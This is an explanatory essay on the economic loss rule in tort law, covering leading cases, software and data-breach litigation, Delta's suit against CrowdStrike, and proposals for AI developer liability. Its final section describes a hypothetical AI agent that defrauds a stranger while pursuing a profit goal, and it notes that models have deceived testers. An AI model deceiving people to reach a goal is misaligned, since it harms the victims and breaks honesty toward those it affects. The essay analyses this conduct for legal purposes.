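# The economic loss rule and tort liability for harms caused by AI

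## What is the economic loss rule, and why do courts apply it?

Under the economic loss rule, someone who loses money through another person's carelessness, but suffers no injury or property damage, usually cannot recover that money in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongs other than broken contracts. The rule is part of the common law, the largely judge-made law of England, the United States and many other English-speaking countries. It applies in negligence, where the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward the claimant) and failed to meet it. It also applies in products liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. Faulty software usually causes only financial loss and, as Musser points out in *Software Torts and Software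 Contracts* (2025), tort law does not generally make developers pay for it.

The English Court of Appeal's decision in *Spartan Steel and Alloys Ltd. v Martin & Co (Contractors) Ltd* (1972) shows where courts draw the line. Contractors digging up a road had plans of the cables beneath it, but carelessly damaged the one that supplied a nearby stainless steel factory. The electricity board shut off the power for 14 hours for repairs. To keep the metal in the furnace from solidifying and damaging it, the factory's staff melted the metal with oxygen and poured it off, which spoiled much of its value. The factory also lost the chance to process four more melts during the outage. The contractors admitted negligence and disputed only the amount they owed. The trial judge awarded £2,535, which the Court of Appeal cut to £768 by two judges to one.

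| Loss | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the melt in the furnace | £368 | Recovered, as property damage |
| Profit on that melt | £400 | Recovered, as consequential economic loss |
| Profit on four melts that the factory could not start | £1,767 | Refused, as pure economic loss |

Consequential economic loss is financial loss that results from the claimant's own injury or property damage, and a claimant can normally recover it. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from either. The factory's lost profit of £1,767 on the four later melts was pure economic loss. Some of the factory's property was damaged, but it would have lost the same profit if its furnace had been empty when the power failed. The damage to the cable did not make the loss consequential either, because the factory did not own the cable.

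### Losses to strangers

The factory and the contractors had no dealings with each other. Lawyers call such disputes stranger cases, as opposed to contract cases, where a contract or chain of contracts links the parties. Lord Justice Lawton, in the majority, traced the rule for strangers to *Cattle v Stockton Waterworks* (1875). A contractor was tunneling under a road when water from the defendant's leaking pipe flooded the works. The water damaged someone else's property, and the contractor lost money only because the job became less profitable. Mr Justice Blackburn rejected the claim, using the example of a flooded mine. If the contractor could recover, he reasoned, so could every worker who earned less while the mine stood idle, not just those whose tools and clothes the water had destroyed. He accepted that the law was perhaps imperfect in giving such people no remedy.

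The U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). The claimants had chartered a steamship that remained in its owners' possession. While the ship was in dry dock, the dock company negligently damaged the propeller, and the charterers lost two weeks' use of the ship. Justice Holmes held that the damage was a wrong to the ship's owners alone. A person who carelessly injures someone or damages their property is not liable to a third party merely because the victim had a contract with that third party, at least where the wrongdoer did not know of the contract.

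Four years later, New York's highest court considered a financial loss that involved no physical damage. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm had certified a balance sheet showing that a rubber importer had a net worth of about $1.07 million, when the importer was insolvent. An employee of the importer had added some $706,000 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and the auditors had included the figure without checking it. They had supplied 32 certified copies, knowing that the importer would show them to banks and other creditors but not knowing which ones. A lender relied on one of the copies, lost its money and won a jury verdict of $187,576.32 for negligence.

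Chief Judge Cardozo held that the auditors owed the lender no duty of care. Otherwise, he wrote, a slip in an audit might expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." He distinguished an earlier case, *Glanzer v. Shepard*, in which public weighers had certified the weight of a load of beans at the seller's request and given the buyer a copy. The weighers had to compensate the buyer for overpaying because informing that buyer was the whole purpose of the transaction. The relationship between the weighers and the buyer came close to privity, the direct relationship between the parties to a contract, and lawyers now call this "near-privity."

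The California Supreme Court's *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) clearly illustrates the modern American position. Natural gas escaped for four months from an underground store outside Los Angeles, and about 15,000 people moved out of the area. Local businesses, including a martial arts center, a day care and a mortgage lender, lost customers. They sued on behalf of every business within five miles, and none of the named businesses alleged injury or property damage. The court unanimously rejected the claim. It could find no good reason to compensate a business 4.9 miles from the leak and refuse one at 5.1 miles, or to compensate businesses but not their employees and suppliers, who had lost money too. Using the evacuation zone as the boundary might give a company a reason to resist a wide evacuation, since it would have to pay for lost trade inside the zone.

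### Products that fail to perform

Contract cases have a partly separate history. In the 1960s American courts were making manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, which meant that the injured person did not have to prove negligence. The California Supreme Court's *Jimenez v. Superior Court (T.M. Cobb Co.)* recounts the reasons Justice Roger Traynor had given for this in 1944: consumers could rarely prove what had gone wrong in a factory, while manufacturers were best placed to reduce the danger and could spread the cost of injuries across all their buyers. Two 1965 decisions disagreed about whether strict liability should also cover a product that merely disappointed its buyer.

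In New Jersey's *Santor v. A & M Karagheusian*, a carpet developed unusual lines soon after the buyer purchased it from a retailer. The court held the manufacturer strictly liable in tort for the difference between the price and the carpet's actual value, although the buyer had never dealt with the manufacturer. The California Supreme Court rejected such liability in *Seely v. White Motor Co* (1965), in an opinion by Justice Traynor. Seely had bought a truck for heavy hauling that bounced violently, and the dealer failed to fix it in 11 months of trying. He recovered $20,899.84 for his payments on the truck and his lost profits, but only because the manufacturer had broken an express warranty, a contractual promise about quality. Without such a promise, Traynor held, a manufacturer should not have to pay in tort when its product fails to meet a customer's business needs.

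Evidence at trial showed that the next owner drove the same truck 82,000 miles without unusual difficulty, after some minor alterations. Traynor thought the new owner's business probably made different demands on it. Courts can judge a danger to life against a general standard of safety, but whether a truck is good enough depends on what the buyer wants it for and what the seller has promised.

The U.S. Supreme Court sided with *Seely* in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), an admiralty case about defective turbines on oil tankers. The turbines had damaged only themselves, and the companies that had chartered the ships sued for the cost of repairs and lost income. The Court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in negligence or strict liability to prevent a product from damaging itself.

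Courts classify a turbine wrecked by its own defect as economic loss, even though metal has broken, because the owner is in much the same position as if the turbine had never run properly. Either way, the owner paid for a working machine, does not have one, and must repair it, replace it or go without the income. Those are losses of the bargain, and a warranty can cover them. Tort law can apply when the defect harms a person or some other property. Section 21 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) adopts this division, allowing recovery of economic loss that flows from harm to the claimant's person or to property "other than the defective product itself." If a faulty heater starts a fire that burns down the house, the owner therefore has a tort claim for the house, while the price of the heater remains a matter for contract.

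### The fear of unlimited liability

Courts defend the rule on two grounds, each for a different kind of case. When the parties are strangers, the main concern is that financial loss spreads without natural limit. In a 1985 decision that the California Supreme Court followed, Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, gave the example of an oil spill. The oil physically touches a limited amount of property, but the spill also causes financial losses for blockaded ships, marina merchants, and the merchants' employees, suppliers and suppliers' suppliers. If all of them could sue, a moment's carelessness might create liability out of all proportion to the fault, and might drive people out of useful activities.

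Insurance is part of the same argument, because a business can estimate what it would lose in a month's closure and buy cover for that amount, whereas a company that stores gas cannot estimate what every business in the region would lose, so insurers struggle to set a premium. Lord Denning made a similar argument in *Spartan Steel*. He reasoned that power cuts happen to everyone, and that most people put up with them, buy a standby system or insure. He thought claims for lost production would be endless and hard to check, and that it was fairer for the whole community to bear many small losses than for one contractor to bear the total. He added that electricity boards were not liable for this kind of financial loss, so it would be strange to make contractors liable for it.

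Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented, and his objections are still raised. Physical damage can also be ruinous and affect a great many people, yet nobody proposes to abolish liability for it. In his view, the £400 and the £1,767 were equally foreseeable and direct results of the same negligence, and it was pure chance that metal was in the furnace. He would have allowed recovery for all financial loss that was a foreseeable and direct consequence of a breach of duty, and left remoter claims to fail on those tests. The trial judge in the California gas case also objected that companies will spend too little on preventing accidents if they do not pay the full cost of them.

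The fear of unlimited liability also fits some of the leading cases badly. *Robins* involved one ship, one set of charterers and a two-week delay, so the claim was not indeterminate. Lord Denning's advice to make up the lost work the next day suits a 14-hour power cut better than a four-month gas leak, after which some businesses said their customers had never come back. The best reply is that courts need a rule they can apply in advance to whole classes of accident. Foreseeability would exclude too few claims, because almost everyone who loses money after a large accident is a foreseeable victim. That reply has force, but anyone who relies on it must accept that the rule will defeat some claims that pose no danger of unlimited liability. The California court seems to have accepted this. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court caps gas company's liability for Aliso Canyon leak* (2019), a post on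 the blog of a law firm that had represented supporters of the gas company, quotes the court's description of its rule as the "least-worst."

### Respect for the parties' bargain

Courts have a different reason for barring a truck buyer's tort suit against the manufacturer, since there is only one buyer and the likely loss is easier to estimate. They reason that the parties have already divided the risk between them, or could have. A seller can offer a strong warranty at a high price or sell the goods "as is" for less. If a buyer who chose the cheaper deal could then recover the same loss in tort, the seller's terms would mean little, and future buyers would all pay for protection that many of them did not want. Traynor thought in *Seely* that strict liability would be especially disruptive because a manufacturer cannot disclaim it. The manufacturer would then face damages "of unknown and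 unlimited scope" for failing to meet business needs that customers had mentioned only to a dealer.

This argument is more persuasive when the parties had a real opportunity to bargain, and it is strongest for two companies with lawyers and insurance. A consumer who buys a carpet from a shop does not negotiate with the factory, and may find that the retailer's terms exclude the loss that occurs. Traynor refused to confine warranty law to parties of roughly equal bargaining power because the sales statutes contained no such limit and he thought it would be unworkable. He also argued that strict liability is justified by the overwhelming misfortune of physical injury, for which the manufacturer can insure, and that ordinary buyers should not have to pay more so that a manufacturer can insure against disappointing some of its business customers. That answer is reasonable for truckers but weaker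 for consumers, whose remedy under *Seely* depends on terms that they rarely read and cannot change.

The argument from contract does not apply between strangers, who have never bargained. A day care center could hardly have negotiated with the gas company over who would bear the losses from a leak. Schwartz's *Economic Loss in American Tort Law* is therefore probably right to treat economic loss as several different problems rather than one. A court misapplies the reasons for the rule when it cites the dangers of unlimited liability against a single known customer, or the sanctity of contract against a bystander.

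### The present American rule and its exceptions

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, publishes Restatements, which set out the common law as numbered rules. Restatements do not bind courts but carry considerable weight. Under section 1 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm* (2020), there is no general duty to avoid unintentionally causing economic loss. People ordinarily do have a duty to take care not to cause physical harm. Under section 3, one party to a contract cannot sue the other in tort for economic loss caused by negligence in negotiating or performing the contract, unless another section provides otherwise. The Restatement uses the name "economic-loss rule" only for section 3, but many courts also use it for cases between parties who have no contract with each other.

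The word "unintentionally" in section 1 excludes fraud and other intentional torts from the rule, even when the victim loses only money. Holmes noted in *Robins* that deliberately causing a breach of contract may give rise to a claim. In *Ultramares*, Cardozo held that the auditors owed even unknown lenders a duty to make their certificate without fraud, and he counted pretending to have knowledge they lacked as fraud.

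Section 4 preserves liability for professional malpractice. A client can sue a lawyer or an accountant in tort for negligent work that causes financial loss, even though they have a contract. Musser describes this as one of the few areas where tort law supplements a contractual relationship. The exception makes sense if clients hire professionals because they cannot judge the work themselves, since they would then also find it hard to write adequate protection into the contract.

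Section 5 covers negligent misrepresentation, a claim for financial loss caused by relying on a careless false statement. The speaker must have supplied the information in the course of business or in a transaction in which they had a financial interest. The speaker is liable only to a limited group of people whom they meant to guide in a particular kind of transaction, or knew the recipient meant to guide. The buyer of the beans in *Glanzer* belongs to such a group, but a lender who is just one of the importer's possible future creditors does not.

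English law recognized comparable liability in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency had asked a bank about a client's finances and extended credit after a favorable answer. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a careless statement could create liability for purely financial loss if the speaker had a special relationship with the person relying on the statement. The agency still lost because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility." In *Spartan Steel*, the majority treated *Hedley Byrne* as an exception to a general bar on liability for financial loss, while Edmund Davies thought it showed that no such bar existed.

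Section 6 applies a similar limit to services. A person who performs a service negligently may be liable to someone other than the customer if the service was for the benefit of that third party, or of a limited group that includes them, and the loss came from relying on it. California reached related results by asking whether the parties had a special relationship. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a notary botched a will, and the intended heir recovered the lost inheritance. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant recovered from a contractor, hired by its landlord, who was late in renovating its premises. In both cases the defendant's work was meant to benefit one identifiable person. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), by contrast, the court refused to hold that auditors owe a general duty to investors, who were numerous and could protect themselves by spreading their investments or making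 their own inquiries.

Sections 5 and 6 generally do not apply between parties to the same contract, so they leave the bargain undisturbed, and the "limited group" requirement keeps the number of claimants small. These exceptions follow the two justifications for the rule fairly closely. The Restatement recognizes duties to avoid economic loss where the reasons against them are "weak or absent."

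### Differences between states

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and the states do not all accept this scheme. Florida has gone furthest in limiting the kinds of cases the rule covers. In *Tiara Condominium Association v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), where a condominium association had sued its insurance broker over inadequate coverage, Florida's supreme court confined the economic loss rule to products liability and abandoned earlier decisions that had applied it between parties to other contracts. A Florida claimant outside products liability must still establish a duty of care and the other elements of a tort, but the rule itself does not bar the claim.

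New Jersey departed from the rule for strangers in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), which rejected an absolute bar on pure economic loss but is sometimes cited as authority for one. A fire on a railroad had closed an airport terminal for twelve hours, and an airline based there sued for its lost income. The court allowed the claim to proceed, holding that a defendant owes a duty to an identifiable class of people whom it knows, or has reason to know, are likely to suffer economic loss from its conduct. The defendant must be able to predict the kind of claimant, the certainty of their presence, their approximate number and the type of business that the accident would disrupt, so foreseeability alone is not enough.

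An airline in a terminal beside the tracks meets that test far more easily than a supplier several contracts away. Other courts have still found the test too dependent on the facts of each case. New York's highest court declined to follow the decision after part of an office tower collapsed and closed a dozen blocks of Manhattan, and the California Supreme Court borrowed a scholar's phrase to call it "a lonely outpost." The New Jersey court also limited tort claims itself. In *Spring Motors v. Ford*, also decided in 1985, it held that a commercial buyer of defective trucks had to seek its economic losses under sales law rather than tort, retreating from the broad approach of *Santor*.

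## How has the rule worked in software and data-breach cases?

Software makers can be liable in tort when their code physically injures someone. Musser gives three examples. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a software flaw made a heart monitor malfunction and burn a patient's heart. In *General Motors v. Johnston* (1992), a computer chip in a truck's fuel system caused the truck to stall in an open intersection. In *Graves v. CAS Medical Systems* (2012), a baby monitor's alarm allegedly failed before a child died. The claimants lost because their expert evidence was inadequate, but South Carolina's supreme court accepted that a similar claim with better evidence would be appropriate.

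By contrast, Musser finds that developers face essentially no tort liability for interrupted business, ransomware attacks or the cost of cleaning up after a data breach. Most freestanding software does not control anything physical, so when it fails, it shuts down computers or exposes or deletes information. A customer whose software fails resembles the companies in *East River* whose turbines failed. If the customer's own clients then lose money, they resemble the factory in *Spartan Steel*. The economic loss rule usually defeats both claims.

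The economic loss rule can bar a tort claim between parties to a contract even when there is physical damage. The Texas Lawbook describes a dispute between Golden Spread, a utility, and Emerson, which had supplied a new control system for its steam turbine. During testing, Emerson's software issued a mistaken command that overheated and damaged the turbine. The trial judge dismissed the contract claims because Emerson had met its only duty under the contract by fixing the software, and dismissed the tort claims under Texas's economic loss rule. A federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal of the tort claims. The result is harsher than *East River* requires, since Emerson had supplied the control system, not the turbine.

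### Is lost data damaged property?

If deleted data counts as damaged property, its owner can avoid the rule. Musser treats inadvertent deletion as a purely economic injury. A Massachusetts judge took a different view in *Calvary Design Team v. Wasabi Technologies*, decided in February 2026 and excerpted in Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026). Calvary had hired a consultant to overhaul its data center and bought storage and data protection from Wasabi. In 2023 an attacker deleted Calvary's data, and Calvary had to pay a ransom to regain access. It sued the consultant and Wasabi for negligence, among other claims.

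The suppliers relied on earlier decisions that had applied the rule to data breaches. The judge distinguished those cases because the victims had kept their data, which became less valuable once outsiders had seen it. Calvary had temporarily lost all of its data, and the judge held that this loss was "sufficiently tangible" to be property damage. Neither supplier disputed that a company's data could be property.

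This is one trial judge's decision on a motion to dismiss, and it is unclear how far the reasoning extends. A program that permanently corrupts a customer's records seems close to Calvary's case, since the customer no longer has what it had before. A crash that leaves the files intact but unreachable for a day is harder to classify. Calvary's loss was temporary too, but if every temporary loss of access were property damage, most outages would fall outside the rule. The judge's emphasis on complete loss suggests a narrower reading.

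Winning this point may not bring Calvary much money. Its contract with the consultant excluded consequential damages for loss of data, and the judge said the exclusion seriously restricted what Calvary could recover for breach of contract and possibly on its other claims. The judge did not decide the effect of Wasabi's customer agreement.

### Data breaches

The defendant in a data-breach suit is often the business that held the information, such as a shop or an employer, rather than the software maker. The claimants are usually consumers who must watch their accounts for fraud, or banks that must replace cards and cover unauthorized payments. Sharkey's *Can Data Breach Claims Survive the Economic Loss Rule?* (2017) lists cases in which, as Musser reports, courts treated the parties as strangers and used the rule to bar recovery.

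The outcome depends heavily on the state. In *In re Target* (2014), a nationwide class action over a data breach at the retailer, a federal court in Minnesota reviewed the economic loss rules of eleven states and concluded that the rules of six did not bar the customers' negligence claims on their face. The same breach could therefore support a negligence claim in one state but not in another, though the court was deciding only whether the claims could proceed.

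Pennsylvania's supreme court went further in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Hackers had stolen personal and financial information about employees of UPMC, a hospital system, and used it to file false tax returns. The court held that an employer that collects such information and stores it on an internet-connected computer system must take reasonable care to protect it. The economic loss rule did not bar the employees' claim, because in Pennsylvania the rule applies only when the duty comes from a contract, and this duty came from the general law of negligence.

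Under that approach, the main question is whether a duty of care exists apart from the contract. UPMC had required its employees to hand over their information, which made the duty easy to justify. A company that sold UPMC its database software would have had no such dealings with the employees, so *Dittman* is much less helpful to breach victims suing a software developer.

### *Delta v. CrowdStrike*

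On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for attacks. The update contained mismatched data fields, which made Falcon try to read memory outside its permitted range and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already disabled around 8.5 million computers. The outage affected airlines, banks, hospitals and retailers, among other businesses. Musser puts the total losses at about $10 billion.

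The CrowdStrike outage hit Delta Air Lines harder than any other U.S. airline. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and cancelled 7,000 flights, which delayed about 1.3 million customers. Delta took five days to recover, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. Delta put its losses at over $500 million. CrowdStrike said the recovery was slow because Delta had outdated systems and refused help, and Delta replied that the offers of help had come too late.

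Delta and CrowdStrike had signed a services agreement in June 2022. According to the encyclopedia article *Delta Air Lines v. CrowdStrike*, the agreement capped each side's liability at twice the fees paid for the subscription term and excluded indirect and consequential damages, including lost revenue and profits. Neither limit applied to willful misconduct or gross negligence, a much more serious failure of care than ordinary negligence. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the cap to keep any damages in the single-digit millions. Delta's chance of recovering $500 million therefore depends largely on proving gross negligence or willful misconduct.

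Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. Seven of the nine counts were separate legal claims, and the other two sought attorneys' fees and punitive damages. According to NBC Philadelphia, CrowdStrike argued in its motion to dismiss that Georgia law did not let Delta turn a breach of contract into tort claims. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on the motion on May 16, 2025.

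The ruling left Delta free to pursue much of its suit, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, a Reuters report. Transportation Today's headline that the judge dismantled most of the suit is less accurate. Delta had withdrawn some of its claims before the judge ruled, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* explains. Jones reports in The Register that everything except the fraud allegations could go forward, and part of the fraud claim also survived.

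| Claim | Position after the May 2025 ruling |
|---|---|
| Computer trespass | Continues |
| Trespass to personalty (interference with movable property) | Continues |
| Breach of contract | Continues |
| Gross negligence | Continues |
| Fraud | Continues in part |
| Product liability | Withdrawn by Delta |
| Deceptive business practices | Withdrawn by Delta |

Four of the seven claims therefore survived in full, and the fraud claim survived in part. The judge dismissed the part based on statements made before the 2022 agreement, but Delta can still argue that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to install an unauthorized "back door" in Delta's systems.

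The economic loss rule featured prominently in the ruling, but press accounts do not identify any claim that it defeated by itself. Delta offered general arguments against applying the rule, including that it would frustrate the intent of the parties' contract. Ellerbe rejected them, reasoning that both companies were successful and sophisticated and could clearly have agreed to avoid the rule. She thought Delta's approach would "eviscerate" the rule.

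Delta's computer trespass claim survived because it alleged that CrowdStrike knowingly did wrong. Delta said it had declined automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had no authority to install this one. Georgia has a computer trespass statute, and the economic loss rule in any case concerns losses a defendant causes unintentionally.

It is more surprising that the gross negligence claim survived, since gross negligence is still unintentional. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had skipped routine checks and sent the update to everyone at once instead of in stages, and that testing it on a single computer would have revealed the error. Ellerbe held that these allegations were enough to state a claim, and noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong." Since she had rejected Delta's general arguments against the rule, she presumably accepted a narrower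 one, perhaps that CrowdStrike owed a duty independent of the contract. Georgia courts dismiss a suit at this stage only if they are certain that the claimant could not win on any facts within its complaint, so the ruling is weak evidence that Delta will succeed.

The case has not produced a decision on liability. CrowdStrike said in *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of the annual report it filed in March 2026, that the parties were still exchanging evidence, and no later ruling appears to have been reported. CrowdStrike has also asked a federal court to declare that the agreement limits its liability. It recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage and related matters, after insurance, over its two financial years to January 2026. It described the amount of its settlement offers to customers as immaterial.

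### The passengers' suit

Airline passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike that could limit their claims. Several sued in Texas for negligence and public nuisance on behalf of a nationwide class. They wanted compensation for replacement flights, hotels, meals, taxi rides and lost wages or vacation days. One also reported anxiety, chest pains and headaches.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the passengers' suit in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* on June 18, 2025, without deciding whether the economic loss rule applied. It held that the Airline Deregulation Act preempted the claims. That federal statute prevents states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier," and it covers common-law claims as well as state statutes. The passengers could not have sued the airlines under state law over delays and rebooking, and the court held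 that they could not avoid the statute by suing an airline's supplier.

The passengers replied that CrowdStrike sells the same service to many industries. The court considered this irrelevant because their own complaint described the software as essential to keeping flights on schedule. It added that suppliers facing such liability would probably change their services to airlines and charge more for them, which would in turn affect the airlines. In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in May without giving reasons. In June the passengers asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

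Without the Airline Deregulation Act, most of the passengers' claims would probably have faced the economic loss rule. The passengers had no relationship with CrowdStrike, and nearly all the losses they listed were purely financial. The exception would be the physical injuries that, according to Chiem, some suffered while stranded. The Act would not stop a shop's suppliers or a bank's customers from suing over the same update, so the economic loss rule would be a much more important obstacle for them.

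### Are programmers professionals?

Software customers have tried to use the malpractice exception by arguing that programmers are professionals. An early success was *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), in which a federal appeals court held an accounting firm's consultants to a professional standard of care because of their "superior knowledge and expertise" in computers. The firm had advised a client on buying and installing a data-processing system. Tobey (2018), in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, found only a few decisions that agreed. An Indiana court reasoned in 1986 that developing software for a particular client was more like giving legal advice than selling soap.

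Most courts have refused to follow *Diversified Graphics*. In *Superior Edge v. Monsanto* (2014), the agricultural company Monsanto complained that a developer had failed to deliver working software on time. A federal court in Minnesota rejected its malpractice claim, noting that the "overwhelming majority" of courts had decided the same way. Courts usually reason that programmers lack the marks of a profession, such as uniform training, binding standards of their own and a state license. The Minnesota court read *Diversified Graphics* as a case about accountants, who were already liable for malpractice.

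Tobey thinks this misreads the earlier decision, which criticized the consultants for falling short as computer experts. That seems right, but it does not answer the point about licensing. Tobey cites the licensing exam for software engineers that Texas announced in 2012 as a sign that the field was becoming a profession. The national body that ran the exam ended it in 2019 after few engineers took it.

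Even if courts recognized software malpractice, it would mainly help clients. In *Murray v. ILG Technologies* (2020), the people harmed were not the software company's clients. A software error had led Georgia's bar examiners to tell some applicants that they had failed when they had passed. Applicants sued the company, and a federal appeals court upheld judgment in its favor. Their claim seems more sympathetic than that of the lender in *Ultramares*, since the examiners used the software to grade a known group of people. But the company had supplied a tool to the examiners, who announced the results themselves. The exceptions for negligent information and services do not fit that arrangement easily, and the same difficulty will arise whenever one organization uses another's software to make decisions about people.

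### Other barriers, and how much the rule explains

Software companies rarely rely on the economic loss rule alone. Their licenses routinely disclaim implied warranties (the promises about quality that the law would otherwise add to a sale), exclude tort liability or cap damages. Musser reports that courts routinely enforce these terms, even when the customer had to accept a standard form. An enforceable waiver can defeat a claim that the economic loss rule would allow, including one for physical injury. Customers could sue for breach of an express promise about quality, but few vendors make one.

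Strict products liability also requires a product, and courts disagree about whether software is one. Musser finds that successful claims usually involve code built into a physical object, such as the heart monitor in *Singh*. A claimant injured by a standalone program might have to prove negligence instead.

Musser calls the rule the primary reason that developers escape liability for economic losses. This claim is most convincing when the person harmed has no contract with the developer. License terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, so without the rule a software company could owe money to everyone who foreseeably lost business in an outage, unless courts limited its duty in another way.

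The rule explains less about claims by customers, because the contract would often protect the developer even without it. If Georgia abolished the rule, Delta would still have to overcome the cap in its contract. Calvary has avoided the rule but still faces an exclusion of damages for lost data. The survey in *Target* supports the same conclusion, since there is little sign that software makers in the six more permissive states regularly pay for financial losses.

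## How would the rule apply to AI in the United States, and how might it change?

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a case in which the economic loss rule would leave the victim of an AI system with nobody to sue. A user tells an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks on a computer, to keep an online business profitable. The agent pursues this harmless goal by defrauding a stranger, who loses money but suffers no other harm. The agent's developer was careless in building and releasing it.

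The economic loss rule does not bar a claim for fraud, but the defendant must have intended to deceive, and neither the developer nor the user did. Ramakrishnan thinks an AI agent that pursues goals can have the kind of intent that fraud requires, but the agent is not a legal person, so the stranger cannot sue it.

Negligence fits the developer's conduct better, but the economic loss rule applies to that claim. The developer is in the same legal position as the auditors in *Ultramares* and the dock company in *Robins*, whose carelessness caused a stranger to lose money. The exceptions do not help the victim, because the developer never dealt with the victim or gave them information to rely on. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and talks about the markets. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice plainly has no claim against the trader. He thinks the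 fraud victim deserves a very different answer, but existing law treats the two cases the same way.

The example is hypothetical. Most of the early chatbot suits that Ramakrishnan lists concern suicide or psychological harm, not lost money.

### Would vicarious liability help?

Some scholars would make developers vicariously liable for their AI systems, much as employers are for their employees' torts. The stranger could then probably recover, because the agent committed the fraud in the course of its task. Ramakrishnan accepts this advantage, but small changes to the facts would defeat the claim.

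If the user had sent the agent to buy party supplies and it defrauded someone in an unrelated exchange, employer liability might not cover the fraud, because employers are not usually liable for what employees do outside their work. If the user had downloaded an open-source model and run it at home, the model would no longer be acting for its developer. The careless party might also be a testing firm that missed the model's tendency to deceive, or a supplier of bad training data, and neither is easily described as the agent's employer.

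Ramakrishnan also worries about incentives. A developer might prevent misuse by training a model to refuse suspicious requests, or by checking users' identities before giving them access to a more permissive model. If liability depended on whether the model itself had been careless, the developer would have a reason to prefer training even where identity checks worked better. This objection is weaker for fraud, where nobody needs to decide how careful a reasonable AI would have been, but the gaps in coverage remain.

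### A duty not to release fraudulent agents

Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty of care that would require developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose behavior would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did the same. The stranger would still have to prove carelessness, but a jury could infer it from the fraud itself, without expert evidence about how the developer trained or tested the model.

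He rejects a general duty to avoid causing economic loss as far too broad. He thinks even a general duty not to enable fraud would go too far. Someone who teaches a teenager to code should not ordinarily face a jury because the teenager later uses those skills to cheat people online.

Ramakrishnan gives four grounds for treating AI developers differently. The first is that many of them have promised governments to guard against this sort of behavior and should not be able to deny that responsibility now, an argument lawyers call estoppel. Estoppel normally protects a person who relied on a promise, and a fraud victim may never have heard of these commitments. Ramakrishnan answers that governments obtained the commitments partly to protect the public, and might have faced more pressure to regulate without them. He adds that courts went further when they developed products liability partly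 from a seller's implied promise to its customers. Estoppel still gives no reason to bind a developer that promised nothing.

Courts have also created new torts when the law fell behind widely shared views, as they did for invasions of privacy. Ramakrishnan expects a large majority of people to agree that developers have a strong moral duty here. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about public opinion.

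Another ground is dependence. Courts have been more willing to protect people from financial loss when they are vulnerable and rely heavily on someone else's care. A person who reasonably believes a fraudulent AI is arguably in that position. Ramakrishnan leaves open whether the duty should also protect people whose reliance was unreasonable. Protecting them would depart further from existing law and increase the risk of indeterminate liability. The answer could decide many cases, since a developer will often be able to argue that the victim should have recognized the deception.

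His last reason is that the developer made both the agent and its tendency to do wrong, whereas the coding teacher did not make the pupil. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), where New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The dissent objected that the loss was purely economic. The majority emphasized that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behavior that he might commit fraud.

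Ramakrishnan argues that developers have a similar warning, because researchers have already seen advanced models deceive people in tests. The comparison is good if a developer's own tests showed that its model was deceptive. It is weaker if the developer knew only that other models had deceived their testers, because the New York court relied on what the bank should have known about one employee.

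The new duty would not cover ordinary mistakes, such as an AI agent's arithmetic error in a company's accounts, because a human who made the same error would not be committing fraud or a crime. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts might also borrow from other areas of law. If an agent repeatedly entered someone's database, damaging nothing but forcing the owner to spend heavily on security, a court could model a duty on the federal anti-hacking statute. He also sees a plausible case for liability when a business's AI representative malfunctions and makes an offer that a customer accepts and relies on.

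### Malpractice without a license

Musser proposes a remedy for ordinary errors in software of all kinds, including AI. Developers would owe a duty to guard against flaws, modeled on professional malpractice, but only to users in privity or near-privity with them. No developer can promise code without bugs, and customers struggle to judge software, as clients struggle to judge a lawyer's work. Software customers rarely see the source code and have little chance of negotiating better terms. Musser would therefore use tort law to correct the bargain, and would not let developers disclaim all liability for bugs.

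This limit would also protect open-source developers, who give their code away to people they have no contract with. Musser cites a survey of 123 articles on software liability, none of which supported making such developers liable.

The law professor Bryan Choi developed much of the idea of software malpractice and has also applied it to AI. Choi argues that software is too complex for fixed safety rules, so courts should ask whether the developer met the standards of a competent professional. He would define a profession by its use of expert judgment, which avoids the objection that programmers have no license. Musser agrees with much of this but thinks Choi has adopted malpractice law's standard of care without its restrictions on who can sue.

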